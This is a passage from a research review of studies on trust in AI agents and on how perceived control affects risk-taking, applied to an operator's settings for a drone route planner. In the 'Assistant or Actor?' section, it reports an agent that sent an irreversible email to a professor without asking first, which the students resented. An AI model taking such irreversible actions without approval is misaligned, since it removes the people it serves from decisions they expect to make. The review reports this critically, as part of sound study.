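In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had an AI agent based on a language model handle six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. People had to judge the plans. Three of the original plans were correct and three were not, so the experiment could measure calibration.

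The 248 participants were in four groups. In one, the agent planned and acted alone. In another, people could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. In the third, they supervised execution and could approve each action, ask for a different one or specify it themselves. The fourth group did both. Everyone then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

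| | Agent alone | Edited the plan | Supervised execution | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Tasks with a correct result | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Most people came close to trusting all six original plans, which would have given them a score of 50%. Between 75% and 97% of each group had calibrated trust on the three tasks where the original plan was correct, compared with between 3% and 27% on the other three. Editing the plans did not make people better at judging them, and on the alarm task, where the agent's plan had been correct, it made their trust significantly worse calibrated.

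Gaole He and colleagues also examined whether trust in the execution results was calibrated. After they excluded cases where editing had made a plan worse, trust was calibrated 64% to 66% of the time in all four groups. Involvement also had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust in the agent.

People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, and people who supervised the execution were less confident in how it went. They also reported a heavier workload. The apparent conflict with the forecasting experiments may arise because participants there chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, while everyone here had to use the agent. Being allowed to change an algorithm's output may make people more willing to use it without making them more confident in it once they have to check its work.

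Involving people improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. The original plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. The agent never succeeded at this task unless people could edit the plan, and even then the result was correct only 10% to 13% of the time. The alarm plan was already correct, and editing it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when nobody supervised the execution. Supervision helped most with planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who hadn't edited the plan. Averaged over all six tasks, the differences in success were not significant.

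He and colleagues think that the plans misled people because they were well organised and looked plausible. The drone's routes would look plausible too, since a route based on a wrong risk estimate looks just like one based on a right estimate. The success rates are out of date because the agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Setting the weight L also differs from rewriting a plan's steps, because the operator can't accidentally delete a necessary step but also can't repair a faulty one.

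### Trust that varies from task to task

People may trust the same agent for some purposes and not for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send messages and run commands on a person's computer. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

One task was to write and send an email to a professor. Average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. Every student mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even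 though it did the job well.

They argue that the students objected because an email can't be undone and another person sees it. High stakes alone did not lower trust in the same way. When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, trust was 3.80, since the students could verify the answer before acting on it. But the email task also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the agent's worse work.

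One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Such an instruction is much like a setting, because the person gives it before seeing the result. The drone's operator may similarly lower L and later object when the planner sends a parcel through the gap without asking. If so, operators who control the settings will still want to approve actions that nobody can undo.

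The study can't show whether control raises trust, because all the students had the same control. It also can't show whether their trust was calibrated. They distinguished between tasks, as well-calibrated users would, but nobody compared their ratings with how often the agent was right.

### Ratings and behaviour can disagree

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) measured both what people thought of a robot and how much they let it do. Twenty operators guided a simulated robot through a disaster site to find a victim. They could steer it by hand or click on a destination and let it drive itself. All of them could switch between the two modes, but for ten of them the robot could switch as well. Each operator completed five runs and rated the robot after each one.

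Operators with sole control over the switching did not report more trust than those who shared control with the robot. Their ratings averaged 4.39 out of 5, compared with 4.71 in the shared-control group, but the difference was not significant. Trust rose significantly over the five runs only in the shared-control group, from 4.6 to 4.9.

The operators also filled in a questionnaire about their locus of control, a personality trait. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions, while those with an external locus believe it depends more on luck or other people. When only the operator could switch modes, operators with a more internal locus trusted the robot less (the correlation was −0.67, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). In the other group, the correlation was not significant.

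Chiou and colleagues found that locus of control did not predict how much an operator steered in either group, although the ratings gave reason to expect that operators with a more internal locus would steer more. The robot drove itself 80% of the time in one group and 77% in the other. The correlation between locus of control and trust is also tentative, because it comes from ten people and is one of many that the researchers tested. All 20 operators had an average or internal locus, so the experiment did not test people who feel that events are mostly beyond their control.

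The design could also test calibration. In every run, the robot's laser readings became noisy for 30 seconds, which made its own driving worse, and operators could see the noise on their screens. If operators took over more often during those 30 seconds than at other times, that would be evidence that they adjusted their reliance to the robot's reliability. An average over the whole run can't show whether they did.

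## Whether feeling in control makes people take more risk

One argument for withholding settings from operators is that people accept more risk when they feel in control of it. Most researchers who have tested this claim studied drivers or gamblers rather than operators of planners. Their results conflict, partly because "control" can mean having a skill that affects the outcome, choosing among options, or physically setting off the event that decides who wins. Operators who change a planner's settings are mainly choosing among options.

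### Drivers and passengers

Horswill and McKenna's *The effect of perceived control on risk taking* (1999) provides the most direct experimental support for the claim that feeling in control makes people take more risk. Ninety-six drivers watched videos of traffic, half imagining that they were driving and half that they were passengers. The researchers measured what speed, following distance, gaps in traffic and overtaking they would accept. *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (Starkey and Charlton, 2020) reports that those who imagined driving chose speeds 9.97 km/h above that of the car in the video, compared with 6.32 km/h for those who imagined being passengers. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures.

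Horswill and McKenna suggest that an illusion of control may explain the higher speeds. But people who imagine being a passenger also have to imagine someone else driving, and they may want a stranger to drive more slowly because they don't know how well the stranger drives. Participants also could not crash. One significant result out of four is fairly weak evidence, too. If control affected none of the measures and they were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one reached the usual 5% threshold.

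Starkey and Charlton had 13 people drive a 180 km route through rural New Zealand, 10 ride it as passengers, and 14 watch videos of it. At 13 places, a tone prompted them to rate how unsafe they felt, from 1 to 10. Drivers gave the lowest ratings on average and video watchers the highest. The difference between these two groups was significant, while the difference between drivers and passengers narrowly missed significance.

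These ratings measure how risky the road felt, not how much risk anyone took. They may also have been accurate, since only the driver can brake before a bend. The drivers had held their licences for 22.6 years on average, compared with 14.1 for the passengers, so experience may explain part of the gap. Driving may also have left the drivers less attention for judging danger. But when they watched footage of their own drive within a week and could revise their ratings, the averages hardly changed. That counts a little against the attention explanation, although people may have stuck to their earlier answers.

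On a test track in Pennsylvania, people chose lower speeds when they controlled a van's speed than they had accepted when it was preset. In *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) had 28 people sit in the van's passenger seat. In the first part, the driver took two curves at preset speeds, and the passenger pressed a pedal if they wanted to slow down. In the second part, the passenger was told to find the highest comfortable speed, using a video game throttle and brake to send commands that the driver heard as beeps in an earphone and followed.

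This arrangement is closer to supervising a planner than ordinary driving is, because the participants set the speed while someone else steered. But the two parts measured comfort differently. Passengers counted as comfortable unless they pressed the pedal, which stopped the van and ended the trial, so some may have tolerated speeds they would never have asked for.

Dow and colleagues also excluded three of the 28 participants (11%) who had held the throttle fully down for at least one entire trial, because a safety limit rather than the person's sense of risk had determined the van's speed on those trials. That makes sense for a study of comfortable speeds, but it removes the people who matter most here, those who requested the maximum speed when given control.

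Control may make other people more careful because they expect to blame themselves if something goes wrong. *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception* (2007) proposes that anticipated regret helps explain how perceived control affects perceived risk. If a car skids, the person who chose its speed has made a mistake, while a passenger has only had bad luck. The drone's operator could similarly feel at fault for a crash that follows a change to L, and might choose a more cautious value than the owners want.

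### Betting on one's own choice

Skill plays no part in gambling experiments, so any effect has to come from feeling in control or from liking control. A 2026 preprint reports three wagering experiments with 74, 66 and 55 people. On some trials participants chose which cue to bet on, and on others they received one at random.

| | Average bet on a self-chosen cue | Average bet on an assigned cue |
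|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 24.5 | 21.4 |
| Experiment 2 | 31.3 | 27.8 |
| Experiment 3 | 21.1 | 18.3 |

People bet 13% to 15% more on cues they had chosen. Bets also grew over the trials, but choosing didn't significantly change how fast they grew. In the second experiment, the difference was close to significant. If operators behave the same way, those who can adjust the planner's settings will take slightly more risk from the start, but their risk-taking won't increase any faster than that of other operators.

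Bets showed no such effect in the experiments by Klusowski and colleagues. In six of their comparisons, people bet part of a small bonus on a number or colour, and choosing it gave them no real advantage. The average difference between people who chose and people who didn't was 0.01 standard deviations. With almost 2,400 people, the six comparisons together would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as those in the wagering preprint, which were between 0.2 and 0.25 standard deviations.

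Differences in design may explain the conflicting results. In the preprint, each person bet on both kinds of cue and could favour the ones they had picked. In the experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, each person either chose or didn't, so they couldn't compare the two. Most operators would be like the people in those experiments, because their planner either lets them change the settings or doesn't. An operator who can change the settings on some flights but not on others would be more like the people in the preprint.

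People may also bet more on their own choices because they enjoy choosing. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, participants gave up some of their reward to keep making their own decisions, whether they stood to gain or lose money, and overconfidence in their ability didn't explain this. But when Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people either pick a chocolate or receive a random one, 69% chose the random one.

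Klusowski and colleagues offer another explanation for apparent illusions of control, which is that choice lets people take an option they already favoured. Before choosing or being assigned a box, 33% of participants in one of their experiments and 26% in another gave unequal odds for three boxes, although the instructions said that all three were equally likely to win. In a similar experiment, people who had picked a box gave it a 36.5% chance of containing the prize, while people with an assigned box gave theirs 30.4%. However, each person's highest rating, whichever box it was for, was no higher on average among people who had chosen, so choosing had matched people with boxes they already favoured without making them more confident in those boxes.

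### When the control is real

A dial that changes the drone's route gives the operator real control over the odds, and people in one experiment bet more when they had that kind of control. Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which a winning number paid three times the bet. In one version, all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, and people who could choose their number bet the same as people who couldn't. In the other, the chances ranged from 10% for number one to 60% for number six, and people who could choose bet an average of 25 cents of their 50-cent bonus, compared with 20 cents for people who couldn't.

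The people who could choose took more risk, but not excessive risk. They could bet on number six, which returned an average of 1.8 cents for every cent bet, compared with 1.05 cents for a randomly assigned number, and they still kept half of their money.

The same thing can happen with the drone. Suppose the planner's L is fixed at 100, so it always picks route C, and the depot also has a van that takes 90 minutes and never loses anything. For a tissue sample with a true L of 700, route C is equivalent to 119 minutes, counting the risk of loss, so the operator should use the van. An operator who can adjust L with a dial can get route A, which is equivalent to 67 minutes, and should use the drone. This raises the chance of losing the sample from zero to 1%, but it is the right decision. If an experiment measured only how much risk people took, this result would look like evidence against giving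 them control.

### Choosing and physically taking part

Gambling studies often let people both make a choice and take part physically, for instance by picking a number and throwing the dice. Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009), in *Active Involvement, not Illusory Control, increases Risk Taking in a Gambling Game*, separated the two. They gave each of 100 psychology students 60 chips and showed them three urns of white and red balls, in which white balls won. The urns were one-half, one-third and one-quarter white and paid two, three and four times the bet respectively, so the average profit was zero for every urn.

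Half of the students chose an urn for each of six rounds. The experimenter, who acted as the dealer, chose for the others by copying the previous student's sequence of urns, so both groups faced the same odds. Within each group, half of the students drew the ball themselves and half watched the dealer draw it. Every student decided how many chips to bet.

Being able to choose the urn gave students some illusion of control, since they expected to finish with more chips, but it didn't make them bet more. Students who drew the ball did bet more, even though they didn't expect to finish with more chips.

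Martinez and colleagues think that drawing the ball is exciting and that excited people accept more risk. They cite earlier findings that aroused people will pay more for lottery tickets and less for insurance, but they did not measure arousal in their own experiment. They also asked about expected winnings only before play began, so they would have missed an illusion of control that grew with each draw.

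Some of the students' beliefs about control were correct. Fifty-eight of the 100 said that choosing the urn gives a player a better chance of winning a voucher, while only 14 said that drawing the ball does. Two of the five players who finished with the most chips would receive vouchers, so a player needed an unusually large total. Choosing the urn with the longest odds makes such a total more likely, even though it doesn't raise the average. The students' inflated forecasts of their own chips are better evidence of an illusion of control than their belief about choosing the urn.

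The experiment could have missed a small effect of choice because it included only 100 people. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, at least twice the difference in the wagering preprint. The much larger samples of Klusowski and colleagues are better evidence that choice alone has little effect on bets.

Earlier studies, as Martinez and colleagues summarise them, mostly fit the same pattern. The evidence that choice raises bets is patchy:

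- Four of five women in a roulette study bet more chips when they placed the bets themselves.
- Choosing a target number in a dice game led to larger bets, but only when the stakes were low.
- Choosing a dealer in computer blackjack made no difference to the bets of 12 players.

The evidence on physical involvement is more consistent. Casino craps players bet more on their own rolls than on other people's. In a card game where nine out of ten cards won a dollar each and the tenth lost everything, people who picked up the cards themselves went further than people who made their decisions while watching somebody else play. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) also cites a finding by Møller and Gregersen that drawing lottery balls raises risky gambling more than choosing does.

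Filippin and Crosetto (2016) found otherwise in *Click'n'Roll*, a careful experiment with 331 people in Jena, Germany. Participants collected boxes from a grid of 100, one of which held a bomb. They earned 10 cents for each box, but lost everything if they had collected the bomb. After they stopped collecting, somebody rolled two ten-sided dice to reveal where the bomb was. Stopping at 50 boxes gives the highest average earnings.

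| What the participant did | Average number of boxes | Believed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped an automatic count | 49.2 | 51.8% |
| Also rolled the dice | 50.3 | 50.6% |
| Also rolled the dice, after extra practice | 49.2 | 51.1% |
| Clicked to collect every box | 47.1 | 51.1% |

None of the differences was significant. Participants in every group decided for themselves when to stop, so although Filippin and Crosetto present the clicking as control over the choice of gamble, the experiment compares different amounts of physical involvement. It can't show what happens when people have no choice.

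It is unclear why drawing a ball raised bets in Toulouse while rolling dice in Jena had no detectable effect. The Toulouse students drew a ball and then bet again, so any excitement could carry over into the next bet, whereas the Jena participants rolled the dice after their only decision. But that wouldn't explain why people who clicked on every box took no more risk, since they were active while deciding. The Jena groups also had only 62 to 93 people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Its data are compatible with dice-rollers collecting up to about five more boxes than people who only stopped the count.

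If physical involvement does raise risk-taking, it is a stronger argument against steering the drone by hand than against changing L. An operator who steers is active throughout the flight and sees each result before making the next move, whereas one who moves the L slider from 400 to 350 acts for a second or two and then watches.

### Ratings, bets and money

Studies of the illusion of control tend to report larger effects than studies of risk-taking. A meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). With an effect of that size, the average person in a situation designed to create the illusion would score higher than about 73% of people not in one. This average is substantial, but it may not describe a single effect, because the measures varied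 so much that the meta-analysis suggests they may reflect different phenomena.

The figure also concerns the illusion, not the risks that people take as a result. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002), a meta-analysis of 27 samples, does not measure risk-taking either. It found that people who believe they have more control over future events are more likely to think that bad things happen mainly to others. The strength of the relationship varied with the participants' nationality, whether they were students, and how researchers measured the bias. This correlation could arise without any illusion, because people who believe they have more control over a danger may really have more.

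A feeling of control can leave behaviour unchanged. In a roulette study that Martinez and colleagues describe, messages that encouraged or discouraged the illusion of control changed how irrationally people thought about the game but not how they gambled.

Money may explain some of the gap between ratings and behaviour. Filippin and Crosetto note that psychologists usually find an illusion of control, while economists, who pay people according to their results, usually don't. In an experiment they cite by Charness and Gneezy, 68% of people preferred to roll the die themselves when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost them 5% of their money. People who wanted to roll the die invested no more than the others.

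But payment doesn't always remove the illusion. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) asked people how much they would pay to make a decision they had no information about, so the authority to decide was useless. People who believed that deciding for themselves would improve their chances offered more. Klusowski and colleagues based their box experiments on this study. Their explanation, that a person with a favourite option has a reason to pay for the right to pick it, could apply here too.

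The size of the stakes may matter more than payment itself. In the dice game, having a choice raised bets when 50 cents was at risk, but the effect disappeared at $5. The prospect of losing a drone should therefore discourage careless settings, unless only the drone's owners would pay for the loss.

### Predictability, quick responses and losing control

Experiments that try to change people's sense of agency often change something else at the same time. In the conference poster *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking*, Imaizumi (2026) reports that delaying the outcomes of people's actions made people feel less certain and take less risk, but did not change their sense of agency. When Imaizumi varied how predictable the outcomes were, sense of agency, perceived predictability and risk-taking all changed. Predictability may therefore matter more for risk-taking than the feeling of having caused the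 outcome.

A dial that redraws the route at once gives the operator control and also makes the planner more predictable. If operators with such a dial took more risk in a test of a settings screen than operators without one, either feature could be the cause. A third group could watch the route change as somebody else turned the dial, which would give them the predictability without the control. A predictable planner may also make the flight itself seem more predictable than it is. Operators can learn exactly when the planner switches from B to C, but that doesn't help them foresee which flights through the gap will end in a crash.

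People may also use controls more when the controls respond well, whether that raises or lowers their risk. *Control Alters Risk-Taking* (Karsh, Haklay and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments using a task in which people inflate a virtual balloon for money and lose the money if the balloon bursts. Each action made a loss more likely in two of the experiments and less likely in the third. The researchers subtly varied how effective people's actions were. In all three experiments, people acted more when their actions were more effective, whether or not they had noticed the difference.

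Karsh and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to act when their actions have an effect, and that high scores on the usual balloon task may reflect a liking for action rather than for risk. If the same is true of a planner's dial, operators with a responsive dial would change L more often but would not generally lower it. Frequent changes could still do harm, because any of them could accidentally take L past 125 or 500. A designer could ask operators to confirm any change that switches the route.

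Taking control away has had opposite effects in different experiments. In *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making* (2016), Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues had people predict where an object would appear next on a circle, and made the patterns harder and harder for one group. In a separate gamble afterwards, where choosing more sections meant taking more risk, the group with the harder patterns chose 9.62 sections on average, compared with 11.83 for the others. That group didn't judge risks to be higher, so a change in perceived risk doesn't explain their caution.

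In *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior* (2015), an experiment from the same group, the patterns stayed easy but the computer carried out people's predictions less and less accurately. This made people angry, and their anger led them to take more risk. The results were similar among 84 students in Germany and 125 in China. So the effect of losing control on risk-taking seems to depend on whether people blame themselves or the machine.

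Limits on the dial may lead operators to take risks elsewhere. If an operator enters 100 and the software changes it to 150 without notice, the operator may conclude that the planner has stopped following instructions. An angry operator can't get route C, but can still approve a flight in bad weather or take on too many flights at once. The experiments involved students and moving dots, so this is only a possibility, but displaying the limit and the reason for it beside the dial takes little effort.

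### What follows for an operator's settings

Changing L resembles choosing an urn more than drawing a ball. But an operator who lowers L also changes the odds, so the size of a bet isn't quite the right measure. In the urn experiment, students had the same odds whether or not they had a choice, so the experiment couldn't show whether having control leads people to choose longer odds. Researchers need to know whether people choose riskier settings for themselves than they would accept from someone else.

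The two driving experiments on speed come closest to testing this, and their results conflict. People who imagined driving wanted to go faster than people who imagined being passengers, but people who actually commanded the van's speed went more slowly than passengers accepted. The van experiment is the better guide to settings because it had real motion and a human driver who carried out the commands, despite the difference in how it measured comfort. Neither experiment supports a confident claim that operators will generally set L too low because they feel in control.

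Even if operators do take more risk when they feel in control, a small bias would rarely matter for the drone. Suppose choosing L has the same effect as choosing a cue in the wagering experiments, and that this roughly translates to treating a crash as about an eighth less bad than it is. If the true L is 400, operators enter 350, and the planner still takes route B. The route changes only when the true L is between 125 and 143 or between 500 and 571, just above a switching point, and the mistake then wastes at most about 2 minutes.

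A few people who choose an extreme setting could do more damage than a slight bias in everyone. If 11% of operators turned L all the way down, as three of the 28 people in the van did with the throttle, the planner would take route C on their trips. At a true L of 400, that would waste an average of 2.4 minutes per trip across all operators. A lower bound of 150 on L would prevent this loss. An experiment on settings should therefore report how many people choose the most extreme value, as well as the average.

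## Whether control over an automated system changes risk-taking

Unlike an operator, most of the drivers and gamblers in those experiments had no machine doing part of the task. Handing part of a task to a machine may itself change how much risk a person accepts. Some experiments vary how much of a risky task the machine does. Others compare people who instruct a machine beforehand with people who act for themselves, which is closer to the difference between setting L and steering the drone.

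### Pumping by hand or by machine

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang report three experiments with the balloon task that Karsh and colleagues also used, in which players lose the money earned on a balloon if it bursts. Each pump earned 0.01 yuan, players could stop at any time, and each balloon had its own hidden bursting point.

The first experiment had a final sample of 55 students, who each played 60 balloons. On about half of the balloons, they pressed a key for every pump. On the others, they pressed the key once and the computer pumped every 0.3 seconds, roughly as fast as people do by hand, until they pressed the space bar. The students stopped after 17.0 pumps on average when they pumped by hand and after 14.8 when the computer did it. The difference was significant, at just over half a standard deviation.

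In both versions, the player alone decided when to stop, but hesitating increased the risk only when the computer did the pumping. A player who takes 0.6 seconds to stop the computer gets two more pumps than intended, so a careful player may stop it early. That could explain most of the 2.2-pump difference without any change in the player's willingness to take risks.

Another possibility is that pumping is exciting, as drawing a ball from an urn may have been for the students in Toulouse. But in the very similar bomb task in Jena, people who clicked on the boxes one by one took no more risk than people who stopped an automatic count.

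### The best place to stop

Students took more risk when they pumped by hand, but that doesn't make the risk excessive. The balloons in this experiment burst at a random point from the 2nd pump to the 45th. If all 44 points were equally likely, a player who plans to stop after n pumps keeps the money with a probability of (45 − n)/44. The average earnings per balloon, counted in pumps, are therefore

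n × (45 − n) / 44

A player earns the highest average, 11.5, by always stopping after 22 or 23 pumps. Always stopping after 17 gives an average of 10.8, and always stopping after 15 gives 10.2. So the students stopped too early in both conditions, but came closer to the best stopping point when they did the pumping themselves.

With 60 balloons and such small sums, a single burst hardly matters, so a player has little reason to stop at 15 pumps. That might still be the right choice for people who would accept lower average earnings for a smaller chance of getting nothing from a balloon. If the students had to learn the bursting range by playing, they may also have stopped early because they didn't know how many pumps a balloon could take.

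The averages also understate how many pumps the students intended, because they cover only the balloons that didn't burst. Suppose a player aims for 10 pumps on half of the balloons and 30 on the other half, an average of 20. Out of every 44 balloons in each half, 35 survive to 10 pumps but only 15 survive to 30, so the surviving balloons average 16 pumps. If the students intended an average of 22 or 23 when pumping by hand, each student's stopping points would have to vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 11 pumps, to produce the observed average of 17.

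The number of burst balloons would normally help to settle this, but the printed figures can't be right. Chen and Zhang report an average of 24 bursts by hand with a standard deviation of 83, although each student pumped only about 30 balloons that way. If every student had always stopped after 17 pumps, about 11 of the 30 would have burst. If the average really was 24, students often aimed far beyond the best stopping point, so the conclusion that they were too cautious depends on the 24 being a misprint.

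### Control over how the balloon starts

In the second experiment, the computer did all the pumping, at ten pumps a second. The 43 students always stopped it with the space bar, so they had the same control over the risk in every condition. Chen and Zhang varied only how the inflation started. After each balloon, the students rated how much control they had felt over the inflation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

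| How the balloon started | Sense of agency | Average pumps |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | 3.77 | 20.5 |
| Player pressed a given key when prompted | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| Player pressed a given key whenever they liked | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| Player chose both the key and the time | 5.12 | no significant difference from the others |

This experiment tested the feeling of control more cleanly than the first, and the effect was much smaller. The students added 1.2 pumps, or 6%, between the first and third rows. At ten pumps a second, that is about an eighth of a second, so a slight difference in timing or attention could produce it. Letting players choose the key, the last step, raised their sense of agency more than either of the other steps but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. Chen and Zhang found no significant difference even between the balloons that started by themselves and those where the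 player chose everything.

Here too, taking more risk would have earned more money. The balloons burst between the 10th pump and the 64th, so stopping after n pumps, for n above nine, earns an average of n × (64 − n)/55 pumps' worth of money per balloon. The best stopping point is 32 pumps, which earns 18.6, compared with 16.7 for stopping at 21.7 pumps and 16.2 at 20.5.

The drone's operator could be in the same position. If the true L is 400 and an over-cautious operator has been flying route A, a stronger feeling of control might lead them to lower L and get route B, which is riskier but better for the owners.

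### Warnings that make more pumping safe

The third experiment added an alarm. While the computer pumped, the word "warning" could flash for a tenth of a second when the balloon reached 45% to 55% of its capacity. The alarm worked on 80%, 50% or 20% of balloons, and the screen showed the rate before each balloon. Fifty-one students played 90 balloons each.

| How often the alarm worked | Sense of agency | Average pumps |
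|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.46 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 3.72 | 34.6 |
| 80% | 3.91 | 37.4 |

Chen and Zhang conclude that people take more risk when automation is more reliable. But more pumps don't necessarily mean more risk here, because the player can use a warning to estimate when the balloon will burst. If the warning appears at pump 30, the balloon's limit must be between 55 and 66, so the player can safely go on to pump 50. The balloons in this experiment burst between the 20th and 80th pumps, so a player who has reached pump 30 with no other information runs a 40% risk of a burst by going on to 50.

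Without a warning, the best stopping point is 40 pumps. After a warning, it is about 1.8 times the count at which the warning appeared. A player who followed both rules would average about 41 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst when the alarm worked 20% of the time, 43 when it worked half the time and 44 when it worked 80% of the time. The students averaged fewer pumps than this in all three conditions. They pumped more when the alarm was more reliable, as a perfect player would, and the number of bursts didn't change significantly.

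So the result is mainly evidence that people use good information. It doesn't show whether they relied on the alarm too much. An experimenter could test that by looking only at balloons on which the alarm failed. A player who trusts an 80% alarm too much will wait for a warning that never comes, and will burst more of these balloons than with a 20% alarm. The same test would work for the drone. Operators benefit if they fly faster routes when the planner's risk estimates improve, but they should slow down again on routes that the planner has little data on.

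An earlier study found the opposite of Chen and Zhang's result, with a less reliable system giving people a stronger sense of agency. Chen and Zhang suggest that the type of error matters, because the earlier study varied false alarms while theirs varied missed warnings. When a system keeps raising false alarms, people may have to check more for themselves and so feel more involved.

### Whether the feeling caused the risk

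Chen and Zhang argue that automation changes risk-taking by changing the sense of agency. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. For the second experiment it works like this:

1. Estimate how much the agency rating falls with each extra level of automation.
2. Estimate how many more pumps go with each extra point of agency when the level of automation stays the same.
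3. Multiply the two numbers to get the indirect effect, which is the part that runs through agency.
4. Treat whatever difference between the levels remains, once agency is in the calculation, as the direct effect.
5. Repeat the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the answers vary.

Each added level of automation indirectly reduced the number of pumps by 0.44 through agency (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), and the direct effect was not significant. Chen and Zhang call this complete mediation. In the third experiment, each step up in the alarm's reliability added 0.55 pumps through agency and 2.14 pumps directly, so agency accounted for only about a fifth of the total effect.

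The calculation doesn't establish whether the feeling of control came before the pumps or after them. The students gave their ratings after each balloon, and the analysis used only balloons that hadn't burst. A student who had just stopped safely at 35 pumps would have good reason to feel in control. If success raised the ratings in this way, the results would be much the same even if feeling in control had no influence on risk-taking.

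The analysis also pooled the balloons of all the students. Confident students may both give higher ratings and pump more, so ratings and pumping could be correlated even if neither affected the other. Because the analysis treated thousands of balloons from 43 people as independent, its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. A better analysis would compare each student's balloons only with that student's other balloons, and would use a rating given before the pumping started.

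The delay experiment by Imaizumi, in which risk-taking fell but the sense of agency didn't change, also counts against complete mediation.

It isn't clear that there is a single sense of agency that could mediate any effect of control on risk-taking. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, found that an artificial partner lowered people's ratings of their own control but raised an implicit measure of agency, which doesn't ask them directly. In *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* (2026), the kind of autonomous robot over which people felt more control depended on which other robots were in the experiment. Trust in the robots was unrelated to felt control, which casts doubt on the idea that a dial will raise trust by making operators feel in charge.

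Kong (2026) proposes separating agency over actions, decisions and outcomes. In those terms, the second balloon experiment varied control over an action, the key press that starts the balloon. An operator who sets L controls a decision but not the action that follows. The results about key presses may therefore not apply to planner settings, even if the mediation analysis is correct for the balloon task.

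### Working with an AI partner

A partner can also change risk-taking. In *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 100 students do the balloon task alone, with a human partner and with an AI partner. The students took the most risk alone, less with the AI partner and the least with the human partner.

The study's title compares the two kinds of partner. People with an AI partner took less risk than people working alone, which agrees with the first balloon experiment. In a later experiment with 199 students, people with an artificial partner felt more responsible for the task than people with a human one, and this feeling statistically accounted for nearly two fifths of the difference in risk. That analysis is open to the same doubts as the one on agency.

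In their last experiment, Geng and colleagues told people whether they had succeeded or failed. People with an AI partner took more of the credit for success than people with a human partner did, but the two groups did not differ after a failure. Since most flights succeed, a drone operator who takes too much credit for each safe arrival could grow more confident in a low L with every trip.

These findings do not show that automation makes people safer. Chen and Zhang cite studies in which people drove more dangerously after receiving a high level of assistance, and note that people who hand over control may stop paying attention. Unlike a player, who has nothing to do but watch the balloon, a driver or an operator can look away.

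### Deciding in advance

In the balloon task, people decide as the danger grows, whereas an operator who sets L decides before the flights begin. The experiments that compare deciding in advance with acting in the moment come from research on cooperation and honesty, which are distinct from risk-taking. A generous person, for example, may be reckless or careful. These studies can show whether giving instructions in advance changes people's choices, but not whether it makes them choose more risk.

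De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied whether people cooperate when a vehicle acts for them. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each had to choose whether to turn on the air conditioning when their simulated car stopped. Turning it on was more comfortable for them but worse for the environment. Half chose on the spot, and the others programmed the car beforehand. Over ten rounds, the people who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

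Follow-up experiments gave the same result. According to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, 1,225 volunteers took part in all. The effect persisted when people could change their instructions at any time, and it didn't depend on whether the other players cooperated. De Melo and colleagues think that people who plan ahead pay less attention to small, immediate rewards. For example, a driver who feels hot wants cool air right away, but someone programming the car in advance can weigh that comfort against its drawbacks.

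In a related study, people behaved more fairly when they acted through a machine, but equally so when they wrote down beforehand what they would do in each situation. The benefit may therefore come from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine. An operator who chooses L at the start of the week may get the same benefit by writing down a rule for late parcels and following it.

*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* repeated the comparison in China and again found more cooperation when people programmed the car in advance. In another condition, the system made the initial choices and people could modify them. The more cooperative the system's initial choices were, the more cooperative people's final choices were. Similarly, if the drone's dial starts each shift at 400, operators will probably settle on higher values than if it starts at 150, even if they're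 free to choose any value.

### A game with a shared risk

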